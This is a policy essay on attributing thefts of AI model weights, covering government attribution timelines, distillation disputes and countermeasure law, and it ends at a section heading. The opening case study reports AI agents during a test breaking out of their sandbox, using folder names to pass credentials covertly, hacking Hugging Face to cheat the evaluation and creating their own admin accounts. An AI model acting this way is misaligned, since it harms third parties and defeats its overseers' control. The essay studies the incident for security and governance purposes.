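In July 2026 investigators traced an attack to a company's AI. Nobody stole a frontier model's weights, but the case shows how much attribution can depend on that company's records.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents, programs that can use tools and take many steps on their own, in sealed environments with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to reach the outside only through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 July agents began exploiting a flaw in that server to reach the internet. They also used the server's folder names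 to share passwords and techniques with each other.

Several agents worked out that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test. One found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and newly discovered flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and download four private code repositories. They sent some of the traffic through someone else's application and stored stolen material in an account at a company called "Organization 1" in the report.

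Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut the intruder out. It made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had rebuilt the sequence of events, knew which credentials the intruder had accessed, and had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible. It did not know which model the agents ran on, but guessed that it was either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

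The next five days went as follows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity on its own research systems, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of them because of the attack |
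| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its own models |

The two companies discovered during that 20 July contact that they were investigating the same incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, says OpenAI was only asking Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face then reported that it had found both OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the Organization 1 account in its own investigation. The next day, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were to blame (OpenAI, 2026).

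The identification came nine days after the break-in began and four days after the disclosure. That is very fast, but it depended heavily on luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to look.

Attribution could also have been faster. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious internal scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. Anyone who knew of these warnings and read the 16 July disclosure could have suspected OpenAI's agents that afternoon.

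### What the developer's records added

Hugging Face already had its own lead, because OpenAI's hostname was in its evidence. But a hostname in an attacker's traffic doesn't establish who the attacker is. OpenAI might have been the source, someone might have broken into OpenAI and attacked from there, or an attacker might have planted the name. Hugging Face had also had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its logs.

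OpenAI's records established who did it. They linked particular test runs to the stolen credentials and included the message board where agents had announced what they had found. They also showed the motive, which Hugging Face could hardly have worked out from its side. An investigator who saw an intruder taking internal data and private code would normally suspect spies or a competitor. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later conclusion that the agent had been trying to "cheat the evaluation".

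Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face and the police would have had to ask Organization 1 and the owner of the hijacked application for theirs, possibly with court orders in more than one country. That could have taken weeks or months, and the records might have led no further than the hostname. Learning which model the agents used would also have done little to identify who ran them, because GPT-5.6 Sol has many customers and anyone can download an open-weight model. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so finding that the agents used one would have drawn suspicion to China without showing who was running it.

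Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since said a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. Companies seldom confess falsely to hacking a partner, so the basic attribution is reliable. The limited review leaves more doubt about how much else the agents did.

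An AI system that copied its own weights would be harder to investigate. The second of Lin's three kinds of attribution, identifying the human operator, would not apply, and the certifier would have to establish whose system it was and whether anyone had told it to act. The system might also control the machines that held the main records. During the July incident, agents could create their own administrator passes for Artifactory, and OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made. A model with that much access could delete or rewrite any logs that the developer had not already sent to storage outside its research network.

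### How long governments take

OpenAI was able to name itself as responsible, but governments usually take longer to accuse another state. The table shows how many days passed in six well-known cases before a government first formally named a state as responsible.

| Case | What happened | Clock starts | Formal attribution | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | Hackers wiped the film studio's computers and published its emails | 24 November 2014 (attack) | 19 December 2014, FBI: North Korea | 25 |
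| Viasat | An attack disabled satellite modems as Russia invaded Ukraine | 24 February 2022 (attack) | 10 May 2022, EU, UK and US: Russia | 75 |
| SolarWinds | Spies hid a back door in updates to widely used network software | 13 December 2020 (disclosure) | 15 April 2021, White House: Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 |
| Microsoft Exchange | Hackers broke into tens of thousands of mail servers | 2 March 2021 (disclosure) | 19 July 2021, US and UK: hackers backed by the Chinese state | 139 |
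| WannaCry | Ransomware locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals | 12 May 2017 (attack) | 19 December 2017, White House: North Korea | 221 |
| NotPetya | Destructive malware posing as ransomware spread from Ukraine | 27 June 2017 (attack) | 15 February 2018, UK and US: Russia's military | 233 |

The median is 131 days, a little over four months. Two of the figures make attribution look faster than it was, because they count from when the victims went public. The tainted SolarWinds updates had been going out since March 2020, about 13 months before the formal attribution. Hackers were exploiting the Exchange flaws by early January 2021, more than six months before that attack was formally attributed.

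Partial answers often came much sooner. On 5 January 2021, 23 days after the SolarWinds disclosure, four American agencies said that the intruder was "likely Russian in origin". The United States named the intelligence service responsible 100 days later. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the Exchange attacks on the day it disclosed them, and governments followed 139 days later. A British minister said in October 2017 that the government was "as sure as possible" that North Korea was behind WannaCry, almost eight weeks before the White House announced the same conclusion.

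Much of the delay seems to come after someone has a good idea who did it. Agencies gather more evidence, agree on wording, decide what they can reveal and bring in allies. They may also hold a finding back for political reasons, so these dates are an upper limit on how long the analysts needed. Governments can move quickly when they want to. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack while it still dominated the news. The Viasat attack came on the morning of an invasion, so there was an obvious suspect.

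All of these cases also ended in an accusation. For many intrusions, governments never publicly accuse anyone, so 131 days would be too optimistic an estimate for the next theft. However, Rid and Buchanan observe that the damage from an intrusion often determines how much effort investigators put in. A confirmed theft of a frontier model would get a great deal of effort from the first day.

EuRepoC, which has a far larger sample, finds that most attributions come within four months of an incident's start, though some take 50 months or longer. By the same measure, four of the six cases in the table took more than four months. One explanation is that EuRepoC counts every kind of attribution, including reports by security companies, leaks by officials, and claims of responsibility by the hackers themselves. A ransomware gang may announce itself within days, and a company can publish without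 asking an ally. EuRepoC notes that official and legal attributions tend to come later, so a treaty drafter can't use its four-month figure to estimate how long a government will take.

EuRepoC also reports that attribution is getting faster, but says its averages can change as older operations are attributed. An incident from 2025 can't yet have taken 50 months to attribute, so recent years will look fast until their slow cases are attributed too.

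Joint attributions, in which several states issue one statement together, are "exceptionally rare" in the EuRepoC data. Rupp and Paulus found that governments increasingly coordinate their accusations. The two findings are compatible because Rupp and Paulus looked only at official statements by four allied countries, while EuRepoC's count includes many company reports. None of this suggests that rival governments would quickly agree on a culprit.

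### Whether AI makes attribution faster

A thief with a fast connection can copy a terabyte of weights in 13 minutes, and even a fairly discreet transfer takes less than a day. By the time a government names the thief, the copy will have been in use for months. If investigators took 122 days to notice the theft, the median in Mandiant's espionage cases, and a government then needed another 131 days to name the culprit, the thief would have had the model for more than eight months. (The two medians come from different sets of cases, so this is only a rough guide.)

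AI models also improve considerably in that time. METR measures them by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026 it found that this length had been doubling about every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates put the doubling time nearer four months. Even at the slower rate, the length would double once in 131 days and almost twice in the 233 days it took to publicly attribute NotPetya. By the time of an official accusation, the stolen model might no longer be at the frontier, and the thief would already have had it while it was most valuable. Sanctions announced then could punish the theft and perhaps deter the next one, but would come too late to limit the use of this copy.

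AI has clearly sped up one part of the work, the analysis of logs. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through its log of the attack and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender submitting attack code from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. An incident team that has not set up such a model beforehand could lose much of the time saved.

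But the faster analysis did not identify the attacker. When Hugging Face published its findings, it knew in detail what the intruder had done but could not name the model or its owner. Those became known when two companies found the same credentials in their separate investigations. In the government cases too, reading logs probably accounts for only a small part of the delay. AI might help analysts translate intercepted messages or compare malware with older samples, but it can't make a witness come forward or persuade an ally to sign a statement. No known published figures show that AI has made official attributions faster.

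AI could also slow attribution down. Faking a foreign programmer's slang, coding style and working hours used to take skill and patience, but language models now make much of it easy. Analysts would have to give those clues less weight and rely more on secret intelligence, which is harder to share.

The Hugging Face case suggests an easier way to save time. Companies that suffer an intrusion could routinely compare lists of stolen credentials and attacker accounts, using hashes so that nobody has to reveal the credentials. By 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of such a match, but they found it only because one asked the other for a favour.

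## Why victims and accused states deny or obscure a theft

OpenAI publicly blamed its own models for the Hugging Face break-in the day after it linked them to the attack. A certifier can't count on the same candour after a theft of model weights. The company that lost the weights, its government and the suspected state may all prefer to hide or deny what they know, and even an innocent party can have good reasons to say little.

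### What the company stands to lose

Much of an AI developer's value lies in its best model, so news that somebody else has a copy could make the company worth much less. Yahoo's experience gives an idea of the sums involved. In December 2014 its security staff found that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of users. Yahoo did not disclose the theft until September 2016, two months after agreeing to sell its main business to Verizon. It then disclosed a second, larger breach, and Verizon took $350 million off the price. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined what remained of Yahoo $35 million for the delay. The fine was a tenth of the price cut, so a company that expected to keep a theft secret until a sale closed might think the risk worth taking.

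Businesses that send their documents to an AI developer would also reasonably worry about what else an intruder could reach, even though weights are not customer data. The developer could face lawsuits too. If someone used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would ask how well the developer had guarded it, and the developer's announcement of the theft would help them prove where the model came from.

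The victim company may fear its own government as much as the thief, because officials might delay its next release or take charge of its security. An emergency trigger could add to this fear if the response included a pause in training at the victim company, since reporting a theft would expose the company to that pause.

OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI about a breach in early 2023. A hacker got into its internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Executives told the board, and told employees at an all-hands meeting that April. The New York Times broke the story on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting.

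SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* gives the company's reasons for not disclosing the breach. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and OpenAI saw no threat to national security because it believed the hacker was acting alone, with no known link to a foreign government. The first reason would apply just as well to a theft of weights. The second would not apply if the model were dangerous, and it also depended on OpenAI's own view of who the hacker was. OpenAI may have been right, but a company is badly placed to rule out a foreign intelligence service on its own, and it had not asked the FBI, which might have known more.

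Fortune (2024) reported that the breach prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, to write to the board, arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak of information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to it. Several hundred people knew about the breach by then, so a certifier shouldn't assume that a secret known to a whole company will soon get out.

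Companies in other industries often stay silent about thefts too. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, and that the same campaign had targeted at least 20 other large companies. Adobe disclosed the same day that it had been attacked, and a few others followed, but most never disclosed anything.

Some victims disclose attacks quickly. Hugging Face published its account three days after the agents' attack ended, when it had shut the intruder out and could tell its users what it had fixed. A developer that had lost its weights could not offer its users the same reassurance.

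### What its government may want

A government may learn of a theft before the company does, for example if its spies find the model running on a rival's machines. If it warned the company and the company disclosed the theft, the rival would start looking for the spies. Under American securities rules, the Attorney General can let a listed company postpone disclosing a hack if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. AT&T received two such delays in 2024 before it announced that hackers had taken call records of nearly all its mobile customers.

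Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat a public accusation as a trade-off among considerations that include the wider geopolitical situation and what allies think and are doing. By this account, a government can be certain who did it and still decide to say nothing, so its silence is poor evidence that it has doubts.

The United States seems to have made that choice in 2015, after hackers took background-check records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that handles federal staff. In June the director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect. In July The Washington Post reported that the administration had decided against formally blaming China, partly to avoid revealing what its intelligence agencies could see. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that September, and he and Barack Obama agreed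 that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. An open quarrel over the records would have made that agreement harder to reach, though nobody has shown that the visit was a reason for the decision not to formally blame China.

Fear of escalation can lead both sides to keep the same secret. Austin Carson, a political scientist, argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes do this without discussing it. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew combat missions against American aircraft from November 1950. They wore Chinese uniforms, and their commanders kept them away from areas where the enemy might capture them. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian over the radio, but the US government said nothing in public. In Carson's view, both governments feared that if the fighting became public, they would face demands at home for a wider war.

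Both governments could also stay silent about a theft of weights, and more easily than after a physical attack, because the theft leaves no wreckage to photograph. Silence could help the victim's government avoid pressure to retaliate and let the thief's government keep using the model undisturbed. A certifier would then hear no accusation or denial, and might never learn that there was anything to investigate.

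Carson's argument is also an objection to having a trigger at all. If secrecy helped keep the Korean War from spreading, a rule that makes thefts public could remove a way for governments to back down. I expect this would matter most in the first days of a crisis. But the Korean secret held because each side could see roughly what the other was doing and limit its own response. A government that has lost a model can't see what the holder is doing with it, so it can't tell whether restraint is working. A certifier could also inform the governments in the agreement without telling the public, which would preserve some of the benefit Carson describes.

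### How much a denial proves

A state that stole the weights will usually deny it, to avoid punishment and keep using them. In May 1960 the United States said that an aircraft missing over the Soviet Union was a weather research plane. It was a U-2 spy plane, and the United States admitted this only after Nikita Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot.

An innocent state will also deny a theft. Iraq insisted in 2002 that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Few governments believed the denial, partly because Iraq had lied about its weapons before, but inspectors later found it largely true.

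Officials who deny a theft sometimes don't know whether their own state was involved. I-Soon, a Chinese company, hacked foreign targets for China's police and intelligence services. According to an American indictment unsealed in March 2025, it sometimes worked to order and sometimes broke in on its own initiative, then tried to sell what it had found to government offices. If a contractor like this stole a model, a foreign ministry spokesman could sincerely deny it. Even a careful internal inquiry might not uncover the theft, because the office that bought the weights would have good reason to hide the purchase.

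Since guilty, innocent and ignorant governments all tend to issue the same statement, a denial barely changes the probability of guilt. Suppose other evidence gives a 60 per cent chance that a state stole the weights. If guilty states deny such an accusation 95 per cent of the time and innocent ones 99 per cent, the calculation after a denial is:

probability of guilt = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.99) = 0.59

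The denial has lowered the probability of guilt by one percentage point. Even if innocent states always denied the theft and guilty ones denied it only 80 per cent of the time, the probability would fall only to 55 per cent. These rates are invented, but the result changes little as long as both are high.

China's response to the July 2021 accusation over the Microsoft Exchange hack shows what such a denial contains. The day after the United States and its allies blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said the charge was made up for political reasons. He said the technical details the United States had released did not form a complete chain of evidence, and he accused the CIA of hacking Chinese targets for years. His objection about the evidence deserved an answer, because the criminal charges that US prosecutors unsealed on the day of the accusation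 concerned an older hacking campaign. But a guilty government could have raised the same objection just as easily.

In the Volt Typhoon case, China went further and offered its own account of the facts. In May 2023 Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies accused a Chinese state group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, of breaking into the networks of American infrastructure, including on Guam. American officials later said the group was preparing to sabotage these systems in a future conflict. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied with a series of reports in 2024. The first, in April, claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to China to get more money from Congress. The third, in October, claimed that those agencies had a tool called Marble for planting Chinese and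 other foreign-language text in their malware. WikiLeaks published Marble's code in 2017, but the tool's existence doesn't show that anyone used it in this case.

China apparently said something different in private. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the infrastructure hacks to American support for Taiwan, The Wall Street Journal reported the following April. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans took them as an admission and a warning. This would make sense if China wanted the hacks to deter Washington, since a threat works only if the other side knows who is behind it. A framework published by War on the Rocks, a national-security website, separates the choice between claiming credit privately and publicly from the secrecy an attacker needs to carry out the operation. A state that stole weights to use them quietly would have less reason to hint at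 the theft, though it might do so if it wanted a rival to believe it had caught up.

An accused state's actions can be more informative than its statements. For example, it could open its suspect model to a sealed examination, which a guilty state would be much less likely to do. A refusal is harder to interpret, because an innocent state also has models it wants to keep secret.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

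The closest AI equivalent so far is a dispute in which American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Nobody alleged that the developers had copied any weights.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

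Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in each attribution. It cited IP addresses, the data attached to each request and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It said the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and had let it trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

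This is the right kind of evidence, and it is fairly detailed. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published a summary and one approximate prompt, not the records, so a reader can't tell how distinctive the matches with Moonshot's staff were. Anthropic also used the post to argue that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. This doesn't make its figures wrong, but a neutral examiner would want to see the logs.

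Other companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told the House's China committee that month that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, also blamed foreign entities "principally based in China", WYSU (2026) reported. He described coordinated campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

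Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation came the month before Trump was due in Beijing. A government trying to protect diplomatic talks might have waited. The US government may have wanted something to bargain with, or may have thought the visit could survive a complaint about companies. An approaching summit therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a government will speak publicly about a theft.

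The memo was about distillation, but the press blurred the accusation almost immediately. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), published the same day, told readers that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models, a description that fits weight theft.

### Moonshot, Kimi K3 and the September advisory

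On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which had appeared a week earlier. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, and that it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted that he did not publicly present his evidence. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

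A day after the White House accused Moonshot of stealing US technology, the company had not publicly responded, according to Hamit (2026) in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. But one employee, Randy Xian, posted a sarcastic reply, quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. By his dates, Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left Moonshot 15 days to train a new frontier model. Within weeks, Antena 3's *CNN*, a CNN report in Romanian, said that Moonshot denied the accusations, so anyone who had taken its initial silence as an admission would have had to reconsider.

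Xian's argument is good against the idea that K3 owes most of its abilities to Fable, but weaker against the claim Kratsios actually made. This is because a developer can add another model's outputs in the last stage of training, which might take only days, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models long before July.

Outsiders could also check some of the evidence. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that users shared a screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but the analysis can't show whether they came from Moonshot's own queries or from conversations that other people had posted online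 or sold.

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies already named and listed the American models each had allegedly distilled. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, they also described the methods used and the signs other AI companies could look for. American developers can therefore check their own logs for the same pattern, but foreign governments can't check those logs.

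However, the agencies' dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company drew on 12 American models to train its R1 and V3 models. The 12 include OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3, but neither American model was on sale in the period they gave. An accused company could use this mistake to dismiss the whole advisory, even though it doesn't refute the rest.

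The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state, saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly stresses that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. Awareness alone would not make the state responsible under international law.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless, that distillation "is a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, and that the accusations reflected American "anxiety and double standards". It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance. None of the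 six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's report.

The ministry argued both that the accusations had no basis and that the practice was normal anyway. A state accused of stealing weights could use only the first defence, since no AI company claims that breaking into a competitor's servers is common practice. This should make a dispute over weights somewhat clearer.

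### Whether distillation is theft

Several AI experts called the July accusations "political" or "reckless", as Shen reports, and pointed out that a model's output is not under copyright. Two days after Kratsios's post, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised acquisition of data, and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial rules, according to Caixin Global. The signatories had commercial interests in the matter. Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of every kind, and Hugging Face, which distributes open models, would both lose business under broad restrictions.

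Others accuse the American developers of hypocrisy. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably also trained on illicitly obtained material, such as pirated books. It cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Chinese models to generate early training data for its own. These points weaken the developers' moral complaint, but they don't rebut the claim about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

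Even advocates of punishing distillation admit that the law is unsettled. Just Security's article proposes escalating sanctions but treats it as a novel question whether outputs collected this way count as trade secrets. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

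The critics are right to object to the word "theft", at least if it is supposed to mean what it means for weights. Using false accounts to break a supplier's terms is still misconduct, and may be fraud. But officials who call both "theft" will find it harder to be taken seriously when somebody actually takes the weights. Google's threat analysts reported on the day of the advisory that hackers were targeting "proprietary AI models and source code", and named weights as a high-value target. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*, a CNN story about the advisory, mentions this in its last lines.

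The two governments disagreed on the basic facts of this dispute for more than six months, even though the queries at issue had passed through the accusers' own servers. No neutral body seems to have examined the records. A theft of weights would leave fewer records of what the thief did afterwards, and both governments would have more at stake.

### Claims of a theft that never happened

A company or state may also allege a theft that it knows did not happen. When a competitor catches up, investors will want to know why, and a company may find it easier to claim theft than to admit that the competitor did better work. A company that published its own weights by accident might prefer to blame an intruder. A government might want grounds for sanctions it already favoured. These motives don't show that the distillation accusations were false, but a certifier should ask what the accuser would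 gain.

Organisations sometimes blame attackers for their own failures. In May 2017 the public comment system of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, broke down after the comedian John Oliver urged his viewers to write in. The agency said attackers had deliberately overloaded the system. In 2018 its inspector general found that there had been no such attack and that Oliver's viewers had overwhelmed a badly prepared system.

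People can also make false claims in good faith. In November 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that someone using a Russian internet address had hacked a water utility and destroyed a pump. Federal investigators found no sign of an intrusion. A contractor had logged in from his phone to check the system while on holiday in Russia.

Companies usually hurt themselves by announcing that hackers have stolen from them, so these announcements are fairly believable. A trigger could change those incentives. If its measures fell mainly on the accused country, for example by cutting off its supply of chips, a false claim could become very profitable, and the owner's claims would be less credible. If they fell mainly on the victim, the owner would have more reason to hide a real theft. Spreading the measures across all the parties would reduce both temptations, but an owner could still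 stage a theft, so the rule needs separate safeguards against that.

Even a confession can be false. In February 2024 a group calling itself Mogilevich claimed to have stolen 189 gigabytes of data from Epic Games, the company behind Fortnite. Epic said there was no evidence of this, and days later the group admitted that it had invented the hack to cheat would-be buyers. But someone who does hold stolen weights can prove it by producing part of the files for comparison with the owner's.

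In the table below, the victim is the company that owned the weights, and the accused may be a state, a company or a criminal group. The inferences are for a certifier that has no other evidence yet.

| | The accused admits it | The accused denies it | The accused stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The victim asserts a theft** | A theft is very likely, and so is the culprit. The accused may still be hiding how much it took or who gave the orders. | The victim's claim is a reason to examine its records. The denial says almost nothing about who did it. | Much the same as after a denial. The accused may be guilty, still checking with its contractors, or unwilling to dignify the claim. |
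| **The victim denies a theft** | Either the victim is hiding the theft or has missed it, or the accused is boasting. A sample of the weights would settle whether the accused has them. | There may have been no theft, or both may want to keep one quiet. Records held by a cloud host or another outsider are the best check. | Very little. The victim's denial is worth only as much as its logs, and the accused may see no need to answer a charge that the victim rejects. |

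## Whether the trigger needs a named culprit

A certifier may be able to prove that a usable copy of a model has left its owner's control months before any government names the thief, if one ever does. The parties to a trigger therefore have to decide whether the emergency measures should wait for a name. The answer depends on the measure, because some work about as well against an unknown thief, while others have no target until investigators identify the thief.

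### What each response requires

| Response | What the parties must know first |
|---|---|
| Warning other states | That a usable copy is outside authorised control, and what the model can do |
| Repairing software that the stolen model could attack | The same |
| Emergency talks | The same |
| Watching for the copy | The same, plus the model's hash or fingerprint |
| A pause in frontier training by all the parties | The same, although the effect depends heavily on who has the copy |
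| Arrests, travel bans and asset freezes | Which people or companies took part |
| Trade sanctions on a country | Which state was behind the theft |
| Countermeasures (explained below) | Which state is legally responsible, and which obligation it broke |
| Sabotage of the copy | Where the copy is, and who controls the machine |

The owner can do much of the protective work because it still has the model. It can use its own copy to test widely used software, find many of the flaws that the thief's copy would find, and report them to the makers. Cloud companies can use hashes to check whether a customer has uploaded an unaltered copy. Other developers can search their own logs for the intruder's methods.

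Knowing who has the model would still help defenders set priorities. If a criminal gang has it, hospitals and banks probably need repairs first, whereas a hostile state might be more interested in military networks. Defenders who don't know who has it can start with the flaws that would do the most damage no matter who exploited them.

### Countermeasures and sanctions

In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a trade agreement, that a state takes to make another state stop or repair a wrong. Article 49 of the International Law Commission's articles permits countermeasures only "against a State which is responsible for an internationally wrongful act" (UN General Assembly, *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001).

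The International Law Commission (2001) warned in its commentary that a state taking countermeasures on its own assessment may itself be in breach if that assessment proves wrong, so an honest mistake is no excuse. Countermeasures must also be proportionate, peaceful and as reversible as possible. Their purpose is to make the other state comply, so they have to end once it does. That rule would be hard to apply after a theft of weights, because nobody could show that the thief had deleted every copy.

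Naming the right state may not be enough, because the theft must also be unlawful, and governments disagree about whether spying through a computer network breaks the law. According to Just Security, Britain holds that a remote intrusion doesn't violate another country's sovereignty, France holds that it sometimes does, and the Netherlands holds that sovereignty is a rule states can break. In *Scenario 23*, a legal exercise from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, someone takes months of vaccine research from a state-run hospital to a neighbouring country, and it is similarly unclear whether this broke international law. The parties to a trigger could settle the point among themselves by making it a breach to take a listed model or knowingly keep a stolen one.

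They would also have to settle who may respond. The Commission called countermeasures by states other than the injured one "controversial", so if thieves took an American company's model, Japan might have no clear right to take countermeasures. But the Commission's rules apply only where states haven't agreed on something else. If the parties agree in advance to stop chip deliveries to any state certified as the thief, stopping them breaks no promise and doesn't need to be justified as a countermeasure. This works only against states that have signed the agreement.

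Many sanctions break no legal obligation, so they count as "retorsion", an unfriendly but lawful act, rather than as countermeasures. In *The Plea of Necessity*, Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) expect retorsion to be the usual response to hostile cyber operations. They cite the Obama administration's decision to expel Russian diplomats and impose economic sanctions over interference in the 2016 election. A government with no duty to sell chips to a country can stop selling them without proving anything. It still needs to identify the culprit in practice, because sanctions on the wrong country would hurt an innocent one and leave the thief unpunished.

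Sabotage is much harder to justify. Countermeasures can't involve force, so a state that bombed the data centre running the copy would have to claim self-defence against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, and copying files falls far short of it. Arimatsu and Schmitt found that by 2021 no state had relied on self-defence to answer any cyber operation.

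Deleting the stolen copy remotely might qualify as a peaceful countermeasure if the state deleting it is right about whose machine it is on. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a victim state gets no help from the state it suspects, breaks into that state's networks, and only then discovers that the suspected state's military took part in some of the attacks. If the victim had found nothing, it would have had a much weaker defence for the break-in.

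### The plea of necessity

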